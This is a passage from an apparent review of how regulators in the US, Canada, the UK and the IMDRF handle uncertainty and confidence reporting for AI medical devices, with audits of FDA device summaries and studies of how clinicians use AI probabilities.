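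The sample also states that the new software performs better than an older device. The new software's specificity is 83 percent (interval 81 to 85), and the older device's is 81 percent (interval 79 to 84). Chance could easily explain that difference. The comparison also uses the new software's 87 percent sensitivity from the development stage instead of the 84 percent it achieved in the final test. A manufacturer following this example could report every interval and still ignore them all in its conclusions.

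### What happens after sale, and when disclosure is not enough

The draft's section on monitoring has no item for the uncertainty of outputs. The FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for changes in performance and for likely causes, such as new patient populations, different input data or changes in users' behaviour, and that they have a procedure for telling users what they find. The word "uncertainty" appears once, where the agency says seeing a monitoring plan may reduce uncertainty in its review.

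This leaves a gap for devices that give probabilities. A change in how common a disease is can worsen a model's calibration without affecting its sensitivity or specificity, so a manufacturer that monitored only those two measures would miss the problem. The FDA does list changes in disease prevalence as something to monitor, which gives manufacturers a reason to check calibration as well.

For most 510(k) devices, the FDA does not require a monitoring plan unless the special controls for that type of device include one. The FDA can also make monitoring a condition of premarket approval.

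In an appendix on transparency, the FDA warns that telling people about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". This includes the risk that a device works poorly for some groups of patients. A company whose software often misses a disease in people over 80 therefore can't assume that a sentence in the manual will solve the problem. It might have to improve the model or exclude those patients from the intended use. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty, because an accurate but very wide interval shows that a result is unreliable without making it safe to use.

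The FDA also warns that a device can appear more accurate than it is if it leaves out difficult cases. It gives the example of two skin-disease apps, one of which rejects more images as low quality. It recommends that manufacturers report how many cases their software rejects and examine which ones.

One suggestion in the labelling section comes close to a warning about epistemic uncertainty. The FDA gives the example of a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and says users may benefit from knowing this "when that rare presentation is suggested by the model". A manufacturer could provide this warning to doctors as a fixed message that appears whenever the model suggests certain diagnoses, without any further calculation for the individual patient.

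Any such message helps only if people understand it. The FDA warns that badly designed explanations and visualisations can "significantly mislead users", and asks for tests with the people who will use them. In May 2026, it finalised separate guidance on the wider subject of human factors, meaning how people use and misuse devices. In its AI draft, the agency adds that manufacturers may need to address the risk of misinterpretation even where a mistake would not cause serious harm. A range around a result would be worth testing with users, since they might mistake it for the normal range for healthy people.

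The FDA's device centre also has a research programme on quantifying the uncertainty of AI outputs. The research may give reviewers better test methods, but it doesn't create duties for manufacturers.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which makes the FDA's usual approach to testing harder to apply. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper defines generative AI models as ones that emulate their input data to produce synthetic content such as text, images or audio (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Covington (2026) traces the paper to meetings of the FDA's digital health advisory committee in November 2024 and November 2025.

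The paper has less legal weight than the 2025 draft. The FDA intends it for discussion only, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). It doesn't propose policy changes or set out what the agency expects from manufacturers. The FDA also doesn't address whether the ideas would fit within its existing legal powers.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in five categories: risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, files on foundation models, and AI agents. None of the categories is specifically about confidence or abstention. The FDA mainly addresses these topics through the consequences of wrong answers.

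It does this with a two-axis framework. The first axis is how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale that runs from information that does not direct any action, to information that does, to supervised actions, to fully autonomous ones. The second axis is how serious the consequences of an incorrect output would be. An app that explains a blood test would normally rank lower on both than one that prescribes a drug.

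None of the framework's axes measures how likely the output is to be wrong. That is reasonable for sorting devices into broad groups before they are tested, but a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular output needs to know both the probability of an error and its consequences. The framework could still help a regulator decide where to ask for uncertainty estimates first. Software that acts without supervision has no user to notice a doubtful output, so it would need a rule for when to stop and call a person.

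Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that software for patients may need stronger controls than software for clinicians, because people with little medical knowledge are less able to recognise errors. A confident wrong answer about chest pain is more dangerous when a patient reads it alone at home than when a cardiologist can check it against other findings.

The FDA also discusses its own uncertainty about a device as a whole. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. If it did, some devices could reach hospitals with wider confidence intervals than reviewers would otherwise accept, and early users would have more need to see those intervals.

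The questions about foundation models matter because many manufacturers will build devices on another company's general-purpose model and may not have access to its training data or internal probabilities. Without that access, they would struggle to use several of the usual methods for estimating uncertainty. A supplier can use a device master file to give the FDA confidential information for its review of another company's product. This could help reviewers judge the model's reliability, but users would not see the information.

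In its announcement, the FDA (2026) quoted Michelle Tarver, the director of its device centre, as hoping the approach would serve as "a potential model for regulators around the world". RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments on the approach gave widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the two axes as a concept but wants the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

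### Canada

Health Canada published its final pre-market guidance for machine-learning-enabled medical devices in classes II to IV in February 2025. In the draft text, Health Canada asks for performance uncertainty in the labelling and output uncertainty in the licence application.

This division between users and reviewers is much like the FDA's. Health Canada goes slightly further for users by mentioning confidence scores, but it does not make them a general requirement.

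The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but Health Canada can attach terms and conditions to a device's licence, including a requirement for further tests. It could use that power to ask one company for better evidence of calibration without changing the rules for other manufacturers.

A binding rule in Canada's Medical Devices Regulations, much older than the guidance, also requires a device with a measuring function to perform within tolerance limits that suit its medical purpose. For software that measures an artery, this supports demanding evidence of how far off the measurement may be. But the rule concerns design and does not by itself require the device to display a range beside each result.

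### The United Kingdom

British law is somewhat more explicit about measuring devices. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which incorporate requirements from an older European directive, the manufacturer of a device with a measuring function must indicate the device's limits of accuracy and state the claimed degree of accuracy in the instructions. Software that reports an ejection fraction seems to fall under this rule, and a statement such as "within 12 percentage points for 95 percent of patients" would be a natural way to comply. The rule was not written for machine learning, and it gives little help with software that flags a scan or names a diagnosis.

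The MHRA began reforming its regulation of software and AI in 2021. Its projects include work on how to show that AI devices are safe, how to make their results interpretable and how to regulate models that change. In 2024 it started a test programme, the AI Airlock, in which it works with manufacturers, approved bodies and the National Health Service to try out ways of regulating products that fit poorly into existing rules. The pilot included Philips software that helps to write radiology reports and a Lenus Health tool that predicts risks for people with chronic lung disease.

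Both products raise questions about uncertainty, because a drafted report may contain a fluent but false sentence and a predicted risk may be badly calibrated for some patients. The Airlock can produce evidence on how to test for such errors, but it can't require other manufacturers to report them.

In September 2025 the MHRA also launched a national commission to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission can recommend rules, but the MHRA or the government would have to put them into guidance or law. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from the two agencies discussed more suitable frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026. Such discussions could lead to a joint approach to uncertainty, since the two regulators have already written three sets of principles with Health Canada.

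### The international forum's draft

The IMDRF's draft of 7 April 2026 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, from planning to withdrawal from use. Like the forum's other documents, it is not binding. The forum says little about how a manufacturer should explain the probability of error, though it counts a missing explanation as a risk.

In the document's strongest passage on uncertainty, the IMDRF says manufacturers should consider whether a device's "limitations, uncertainty, and performance" are acceptable for a particular clinical use. It says this depends on how serious the condition is, whether a later step in the workflow would catch an error, and whether the device can trigger treatment without a clinician's involvement. Software that sorts scans for a radiologist who will read all of them could therefore be acceptable with more uncertainty than software that adjusts an insulin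 dose by itself.

The IMDRF also recognises that uncertainty estimates may stop being valid in a new setting, and lists "misaligned performance and calibration if context-of-use differs from validation" among the risks after sale. To deal with unfamiliar inputs, which it names as another risk, it recommends testing a model with noisy, unusual and deliberately misleading data, and telling users the conditions under which it works. But it does not ask that the device detect an unfamiliar case or abstain from answering.

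The forum wants manufacturers that use another company's general-purpose model to assess and document its known limitations, possible biases and "uncertainties". If the model generates text, they should also consider how much its answers vary and how easily it makes things up. After sale, they need to distinguish ordinary variation in answers from a real decline in performance. A manufacturer could do this by running a fixed set of questions several times before launch, recording the normal range of scores, and investigating later scores outside that range.

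The appendices are less useful. The IMDRF lists common performance measures, including accuracy, recall (another name for sensitivity) and average squared error, but no measure of calibration. It does not mention confidence intervals in this list or in its list of labelling elements. A manufacturer using only the appendices could report every suggested figure without saying how precise any of them was.

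**Perplexity** is the only listed measure that the IMDRF connects with uncertainty. It reflects how uncertain a language model's predictions of the next word are. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. Low perplexity is weak evidence of medical reliability, because a model can predict the wording of a typical radiology report very well and still place the tumour in the wrong lung.

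The IMDRF and the FDA also use "precision" differently. In the IMDRF's appendix, it means the share of positive results that are correct, which is the usual meaning in machine learning. In the FDA's model card, it means reproducibility, or agreement between measurements. A company that wrote "precision: 90 percent" could therefore leave readers unsure which it meant.

### How the documents compare

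| Document | Legal force | Kind of uncertainty asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Joint transparency principles (2024) | Voluntary | "Confidence intervals" for outputs, with an unclear meaning |
| FDA order on heart-imaging software | Binding for that type of device | Confidence intervals for test results |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (2025) | None as a draft; recommendations once final | Confidence intervals for all performance estimates; repeatability and reproducibility where feasible; calibration for some devices; uncertainty in the reference standard |
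| FDA discussion paper on generative AI (2026) | None; invites comments | No category of its own; covers the consequences of wrong outputs and the FDA's uncertainty before sale |
| Health Canada's pre-market guidance | Recommendations; licence conditions can bind one manufacturer | In the draft text, performance uncertainty for users and output uncertainty for reviewers |
| Canada's Medical Devices Regulations | Binding | Suitable tolerance limits for measuring devices |
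| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | Stated limits of accuracy for measuring devices |
| MHRA's AI Airlock and national commission | None; they produce evidence and advice | No duty to report any kind |
| IMDRF draft on the AI life cycle (2026) | None unless a country adopts it | Uncertainty as a factor in judging performance; probability of error and poor calibration as risks |

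## What do manufacturers disclose in practice?

Most of what outsiders know about the testing of authorised devices comes from the summaries the FDA publishes after its decisions. The manufacturer usually writes the summary for a 510(k) device, and the description of testing can run from a few sentences to several pages. Researchers who audited the summaries found that most don't give a figure for sensitivity. None of their audits reports how many summaries give confidence intervals.

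### A benchmark of 519 summaries

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, August 2026) audited FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. The team searched 1,105 summaries by computer for words such as "robustness", "bias" and "repeatability". Seven researchers then judged, yes or no, whether each summary contained real evidence for each of six principles of trustworthy AI from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline. The principles are fairness, universality (testing across sites, devices or datasets), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

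The team excluded 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence and scored the other 519. Of these, 57.6 percent had evidence of robustness, 25.0 percent of fairness and 3.5 percent of explainability. No summary covered all six principles, and 24.7 percent covered none of them. It is unclear how this last group differs from the excluded summaries. If the excluded summaries had no relevant evidence, only 27 percent of all 1,105 had evidence of robustness.

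The robustness score is also a poor guide to uncertainty. A summary could earn it with an uncertainty estimate, a stress test or a method for handling missing data. Most of the evidence concerned repeatability and reproducibility. The researchers grouped confidence scores and probability maps, which might show uncertainty about one patient's result, under explainability, so at most 18 of the 519 summaries got credit for them. Their listed keywords don't include "uncertainty", "confidence interval" or "calibration", but they checked summaries without any keywords by hand, which may have caught some that the search missed.

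### Accuracy figures and confidence intervals

In three audits from 2025, researchers recorded whether each device's public documents contained specific measures of accuracy, without grading the quality of those measures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) started with 903 devices listed by August 2024 and looked for accuracy figures in the 505 with a clinical performance study. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 devices authorised in 2024.

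| Item in the public documents | 691 devices, 1995 to July 2023 | 505 devices with a clinical study, to August 2024 | 168 devices, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 24.0% | 36.2% | 32.1% |
| Specificity | 22.0% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| AUROC | 6.2% | 16.2% | No share given |
| Subgroups by sex | 7.1% | 28.7% | No results by sex |
| Subgroups by age | 5.4% | 23.2% | No results by age |
| Confidence intervals | Not counted | Not counted | Collected, but no share given |
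| Calibration | Looked for, but no share given | Not counted | Not counted |

The highest figures in the table are high partly because of which devices the percentages are based on. Windecker and colleagues found a sensitivity figure for 183 devices, which is 36.2 percent of those with a clinical study but only 20 percent of all 903. They also counted any information on subgroups, whereas Lin and colleagues counted only separate performance results. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity for 29.2 percent of devices, but later write that "less than one-fifth" disclosed them.

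Sensitivity doesn't suit every device, so leaving it out is not always a failure of disclosure. Software that measures an artery, for example, needs a figure such as average error instead. But a manufacturer that doesn't publish sensitivity can't publish a confidence interval for it. At most 24 percent of the devices in the oldest sample, and 32 percent of those from 2024, could have had a public interval, and the true shares may be much lower.

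The audits also disagree about a simpler fact, how many devices were clinically tested. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 56 percent of devices. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found clinical testing for only 29 percent of 717 radiology devices. About three-quarters of all devices are in radiology, so even if every other device had been clinically tested, the overall share would be about 46 percent. The two teams must have counted different things as clinical testing.

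Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to analyze 1,227 summaries from 1995 to 2025 and found clinical testing in 54 percent. The model's answers about clinical testing matched those of human readers for 81 percent of a sample. A similar tool could count confidence intervals across all the summaries, which would be easier because an interval is a specific kind of number.

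### Test sizes and subgroups

If a summary omits the confidence interval for sensitivity, a reader can calculate it from the number of patients with the disease and the number of those patients the device flagged. But Lin and colleagues found a total sample size for only 46.7 percent of devices. The median was 300 people, with a range of 5 to 374,160. If 30 of 300 people had the disease and the device flagged 27 of them, its sensitivity would be 90 percent, with a Wilson interval from about 74 to 97 percent.

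Results for subgroups of patients, such as women or older people, are rarer. Lin and colleagues found them for only 60 devices, or 8.7 percent. In the 2024 sample, 43.5 percent of summaries gave the patients' sex and 15.5 percent their race or ethnicity. These details show who took part in the tests, but not whether the device worked equally well for each group.

Published studies add only a little information. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 validation studies published between 2010 and November 2024, covering 252 commercial radiology products. Researchers gave the number of patients by sex, age or race in 392 of the studies, but gave both the numbers and the results for the same groups in only 77.

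Walston and colleagues show how much an overall figure can hide. If a group makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest sensitivity it could have is

1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ x

Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 84 percent, and 47 of every 100 patients with the disease are women. The device misses 16 of the 100. If all 16 were women, it would find the disease in only 31 of 47 women, or 66 percent. If a group made up 14 percent of patients with the disease, the device could miss every one of them and still have the same overall sensitivity. Such extreme results are unlikely, but a reader who has only the overall figure can't rule them out. Publishing subgroup results would not always be enough. The team estimates that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software may have too few patients to compare men and women reliably.

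### Uncertainty about one patient's result

*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) recorded what 104 products for interpreting medical images show their users. The FDA cleared these products between January 2016 and October 2023, and two researchers checked each product's summary. Most products gave a yes-or-no result, such as a flag on a scan. Some gave a numerical score, and fewer gave a category such as low, medium or high suspicion. McNamara and colleagues did not record whether the scores were calibrated, whether any came with a range, or whether a product could abstain. The other audits did not count abstention either.

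The FDA's device categories help explain why yes-or-no results are so common. Triage devices made up 59 percent of the products, and their main output is a flag. Software that marks suspicious spots on an image counts as a detection device, but if it also scores each spot, it counts as a detection and diagnosis device. A manufacturer that wants to show doctors a probability may therefore have to seek authorisation for a different type of device and submit different evidence.

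### Products sold in Britain and elsewhere

None of these audits covers documents published by Health Canada, and evidence on British products is limited. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* identified 26 products that analyse images of stained tissue and are approved for the European or British market. Manufacturers had brought 24 of them to market under older European rules that did not require independent review of these products. Fewer than half had a peer-reviewed publication on their clinical validation, and some did not appear in public databases.

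Another audit, *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the transparency of 14 radiology products with the European CE mark, which Great Britain also accepts for many devices. The scores covered intended use, development, ethics, validation and warnings about deployment. They ranged from 6.4 percent of the available points for SenseCare Lung to 60.9 percent for Vara. All 14 manufacturers described their product's inputs and outputs, but only five gave the number of samples in each class, such as healthy and diseased. Those numbers would help a hospital identify diseases that were rare in the training data.

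### Two more informative summaries

Individual summaries can be better than the averages suggest. The US summary for THINQ, CorticoMetrics software that measures structures in brain scans, is one example. According to Lin and colleagues, the company compared the software's results with expert-labelled images and tested the reproducibility of those results on repeated scans. A doctor tracking a patient's brain volume over several years needs both kinds of evidence.

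A Japanese summary comes closer to reporting uncertainty in a form readers can check. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists the published test results of 20 products approved in Japan. The manufacturer of one product for detecting COVID-19 tested it on 217 cases, 112 of them positive, and reported a sensitivity of 87.5 percent and a specificity of 37.1 percent at "medium or higher confidence". These percentages match 98 of the 112 positive cases and 39 of the 105 negative cases, so the manufacturer seems to have counted a case as positive when the software's confidence was at least medium.

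The manufacturer published the case numbers, so readers can calculate a Wilson interval for sensitivity of about 80 to 92 percent. Specificity was 37.1 percent, which means that nearly two-thirds of the people without COVID-19 got a result of medium or higher confidence, so "medium" is weak evidence of disease. The manufacturer could have made this clearer by giving the share of correct results at each confidence level. It also did not break the results down by age or sex.

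### Did disclosure change after 2021 and 2024?

Some kinds of disclosure increased after the regulators published the GMLP principles in October 2021. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared in 2021 or later. The share with separate results for subgroups rose from 2.5 to 19.3 percent, and the share with measures of efficacy rose from 23.8 to 35.8 percent. But the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8 to 13.4 percent. The later group also includes devices cleared in 2021 before the principles came out.

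The benchmark by Salih and colleagues shows similarly mixed results. The share of summaries with evidence of fairness rose from 12.8 percent in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2025, while the share with evidence of usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 percent. The odds that a summary covered at least three of the six principles grew by an estimated 2 percent a year, with a confidence interval from a 12 percent fall to a 19 percent rise. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but also with the odds doubling over the four years.

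It is too early to judge the transparency principles of June 2024. Almarie and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise a device that year. At that pace, a manufacturer that applied on the day the principles came out would have received its decision around 22 November. Most devices authorised in 2024 were therefore probably submitted before the principles came out, with most of their testing already finished. The only full year of data since then is 2025.

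Even a clear rise in disclosure would not show that the principles caused it. The FDA published an action plan on AI software in 2021 and draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and its reviewers may have changed what they asked for. The mix of devices also changed, and measures such as sensitivity suit some types better than others. The principles reached all manufacturers at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could look at a country that had not adopted them, but many companies sell the same product with similar documents in several countries.

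### What public summaries leave out

Manufacturers give the FDA much more than they publish. Petrick and colleagues explain that reviewers want an engineering description of the model, including how the developers tuned its thresholds and calibrated it. Reviewers also want a test set large enough for "sufficiently small error bars". The public often can't even learn what kind of model a device uses. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues found in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* that only 55.8 percent of 1,016 devices had a public description that named a technique, even one as broad as "machine learning".

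The FDA may therefore have seen confidence intervals or calibration results that a device's public summary leaves out. The agency regularly puts applications on hold over weak performance testing, which suggests that its reviewers look for such evidence. But outsiders can't confirm this for a particular device, because the full application is confidential.

Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, also distinguish between what manufacturers submit, what reviewers evaluate and what the public sees. They argue that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail and still give readers little help in judging whether a device is fair, or who is responsible if it isn't. They present this as a hypothesis and did not audit any summaries, so their paper adds no figures on how often subgroup results are missing.

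The same limit applies to evidence about patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes the research team as cautioning that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". The team adds that the agency has sources clinicians cannot read, such as its database of adverse events. That example is wrong, because Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used the public version of the database.

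The audits also provide little evidence about whether manufacturers follow the transparency principles. The principles mainly concern what users see on the screen, in the manual and in training, but most of the researchers read only the summaries. A manufacturer could print an interval for every accuracy figure in its manual and still appear in these audits to report none.

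## Does reporting uncertainty lead to better decisions?

Uncertainty estimates can identify many of the cases a device is likely to get wrong, but showing them to clinicians has not reliably improved diagnosis. The evidence that the estimates identify errors is fairly good, at least in breast screening. There is less evidence that users understand the estimates and act on them sensibly, because few experiments compare the same AI with and without them. In large screening studies, patients did as well or better when AI helped decide how radiologists read each scan, but those studies did not test the effect of showing a probability or a range.

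### What a single answer leaves out

The invented chest-pain case from Humpherys and Jones, in which reflux is the most likely cause but the patient's weighted 30-day risk is 5.57 percent, is easier to follow with 1,000 such patients:

| Cause | Patients | Risk with this cause | Expected deaths or cardiac arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 520 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle pain | 180 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
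| Acute coronary syndrome | 180 | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| All causes | 1,000 | 5.57% | 55.7 |

If all 1,000 patients had reflux, only one would die or have a cardiac arrest. A tear in the aorta is the least likely cause, but it accounts for more than a third of the expected events.

The weighted risk equals this patient's own risk if the tool's probabilities are correct and nothing else about the patient changes the risk once the cause is known.

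Small departures from these assumptions don't matter much here. If the true probability of a torn aorta were 1 percent instead of 4, with the other 3 percentage points going to reflux, the weighted risk would be 4.1 percent. If acute coronary syndrome carried a 5 percent risk for this patient instead of 15, the weighted risk would be 3.8 percent. Both are about 40 times the figure for reflux. But Humpherys and Jones warn that a large departure from the second assumption can make the weighted risk less accurate than a well-chosen label. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because it concerns how often each cause occurs, not how dangerous it is for a particular patient.

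The bound B, described earlier, shows when the label is certain to lead to the same decision as the full set of probabilities. For the chest-pain patient, B is 0.48 × 49.9, or about 24 percentage points. Suppose an insurer pays for a CT scan when the risk is at least 2 percent. The risk for reflux is only 1.9 points below that threshold, much less than B, so agreement isn't guaranteed, and here the decisions differ. The tool would have to give reflux a probability above 96 percent to guarantee the same decision.

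The decisions can be the same even when a case fails this test. For example, if the tool gave 70 percent to reflux and 30 percent to muscle pain, B would be 15 points, but the label's risk and the weighted risk would both be 0.1 percent.

A hospital that receives only labels can still avoid part of the error by using the rate of later death or cardiac arrest among patients the tool labelled "reflux", instead of the rate among people who really have reflux. The labelled group's rate is usually more realistic because it includes patients whose heart attacks or torn aortas the tool missed. However, this rate is the same for a patient with a 52 percent probability of reflux and one with a 99 percent probability. Humpherys and Jones argue that a fair test of reporting probabilities should compare them with the labelled group's rate, which is harder to beat than the rate for true reflux.

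A partial list of probabilities can be enough, provided the tool also reports how much probability it left out. If the insurer sees only reflux and muscle pain and scales their probabilities up to 100 percent, it calculates a risk of 0.1 percent. If it also knows that other causes account for 30 percent of the probability and carry risks of 10 to 50 percent, it can calculate a total risk between 3.1 and 15.1 percent and approve the scan.

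Humpherys and Jones leave open whether clinicians decide better when they see probabilities.

### Do the estimates identify likely errors?

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test on 41,469 Dutch screening mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used a model that estimated the probability of cancer for each mammogram and how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low, the model's output alone determined whether to recall the woman for more tests; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The team chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested the method on the other half.

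The uncertainty estimate rated the model's output as certain for about 38 percent of the mammograms. The model's AUROC was 0.96 for those and 0.87 for the rest, so the estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. The combined method found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.7 for standard reading by two radiologists, and recalled almost the same share of women.

The results for the confident group are less precise than the size of the dataset suggests, because that group probably contained about 80 cancers. The model's sensitivity there was 85.4 percent, with a Wilson interval from roughly 76 to 92 percent, while the two radiologists reached 88.9 percent. The model also missed, with high confidence, at least one cancer that the radiologists had found, in a woman aged 52. An uncertainty estimate can't flag such a mistake, because the estimate itself is wrong.

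Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would more often need radiologists to read their mammograms. The uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average prediction, which combines noise in the image with gaps in the model's knowledge. A hospital could use this measure to decide which scans to refer, but not to tell whether a better image would help.

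Mariya's test using medical exam questions, described earlier, suggests the same conclusion, since the better model made far fewer errors on the questions it was most confident about.

Prediction sets have a different weakness. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets from three conformal methods with the answers that several experts gave for the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. A doctor who follows up every class in such a set may order needless tests, even though the sets meet their statistical guarantee.

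*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) compares how well AI agents detect errors when they receive a prediction alone and when they also receive its uncertainty. The study does not include clinicians. An improvement among the agents is evidence that the uncertainty estimates contain useful information, but doctors may not use that information in the same way.

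### What clinicians do with probabilities and confidence scores

Kompa and colleagues, who argued in 2021 for devices that can answer "I don't know", assumed that a physician could discount or disregard an uncertain prediction. Experiments from the same period showed that wrong predictions are hard to disregard. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with 40 AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The suggestions were plain categories, so the study does not show whether a probability would have made the readers more cautious.

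In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Before starting, participants studied 50 examples of the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test.

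The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and their own estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's when they could see them. Yet their average accuracy did not improve, and they took 4 percent longer. The average combines better results when the AI was confident that a disease was absent with worse results when its probability was in the middle of the range. A probability near 50 percent is an honest statement of uncertainty, but in this experiment it led to more wrong decisions than having no AI.

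Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to double counting. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 60 percent, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI's result reflects the same shadow. On its own, that result would triple the odds, but it should raise them by only a fifth for someone who has already seen the shadow, to 1.8 to 1, or 64 percent. A radiologist who treats the result as separate evidence triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent.

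The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight. In the researchers' model, double counting can make decisions worse, while underweighting alone would only lose some of the AI's benefit. The researchers propose sending most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. They add that joint reading would suit many more cases if training could correct these errors, although 50 examples and a comprehension test were evidently not enough.

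No group in the experiment saw the AI's answer as a plain yes or no, so the experiment can't show whether probabilities are better or worse than labels. It also gives little help in choosing who should see probabilities. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analyses the same experiment, which used 324 patient cases. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither a radiologist's characteristics nor baseline performance predicted the benefit of AI assistance.

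Smaller studies suggest that clinicians respond to a confidence score whether or not it is reliable. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer cases. High scores raised their trust in the AI but made them rely on it too much, and their accuracy fell. Low scores reduced both their trust in the AI and their agreement with it. If a device's confidence scores are too high, displaying them could therefore do more harm than leaving them out.

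In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers three X-ray examinations each, first without AI feedback, then with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally with its diagnosis and percentage confidence. They deliberately chose an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the patient had a fracture or other abnormality. Everyone saw the percentage together with the diagnosis, so their effects can't be separated. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which was reasonable given how often it was wrong.

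In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw blood cell images with a model's answer and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. Even if the responses had been independent, the Wilson interval would run from 25 to 58 percent. The study didn't test whether the experts would have agreed more often without the score. When the researchers added an explanation of the uncertainty, the experts' confidence tended to rise for correct answers and fall for wrong ones.

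*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise and explain diagnoses for which the evidence is incomplete. Medical experts assessed 200 cases with or without its help. Those with help recognised uncertain cases 10.7 percent better and explained the uncertainty 26.3 percent better, but their diagnostic accuracy did not substantially improve.

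The assisted experts' initial diagnoses were wrong in 38 of the 200 cases. ConfiDx's diagnosis differed from the expert's in 28 of those cases and in 14 of the 162 that the expert had diagnosed correctly. When the two diagnoses differed, the expert was wrong two-thirds of the time, compared with 6 percent when they matched. A difference was therefore a good reason for the expert to reconsider, but it did not show which diagnosis was right.

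*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, that would isolate the effect of showing clinicians a confidence interval. About 100 clinicians will each assess eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Only some of the AI's probabilities will come with a 95 percent confidence interval, and half of the cases will have misleading predictions. Showing an interval with an individual patient's prediction matches the per-patient reading of the transparency principles. The registry entry lists the trial as not yet open to participants.

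The same trial will test a possible remedy for underweighting. Clinicians will first state their own probability for each diagnosis, and in some cases the software will then combine it with the AI's evidence. This spares clinicians the arithmetic, but the software could repeat the double-counting error if it treats the clinician's estimate and the AI's evidence as independent.

### When the device declines to answer

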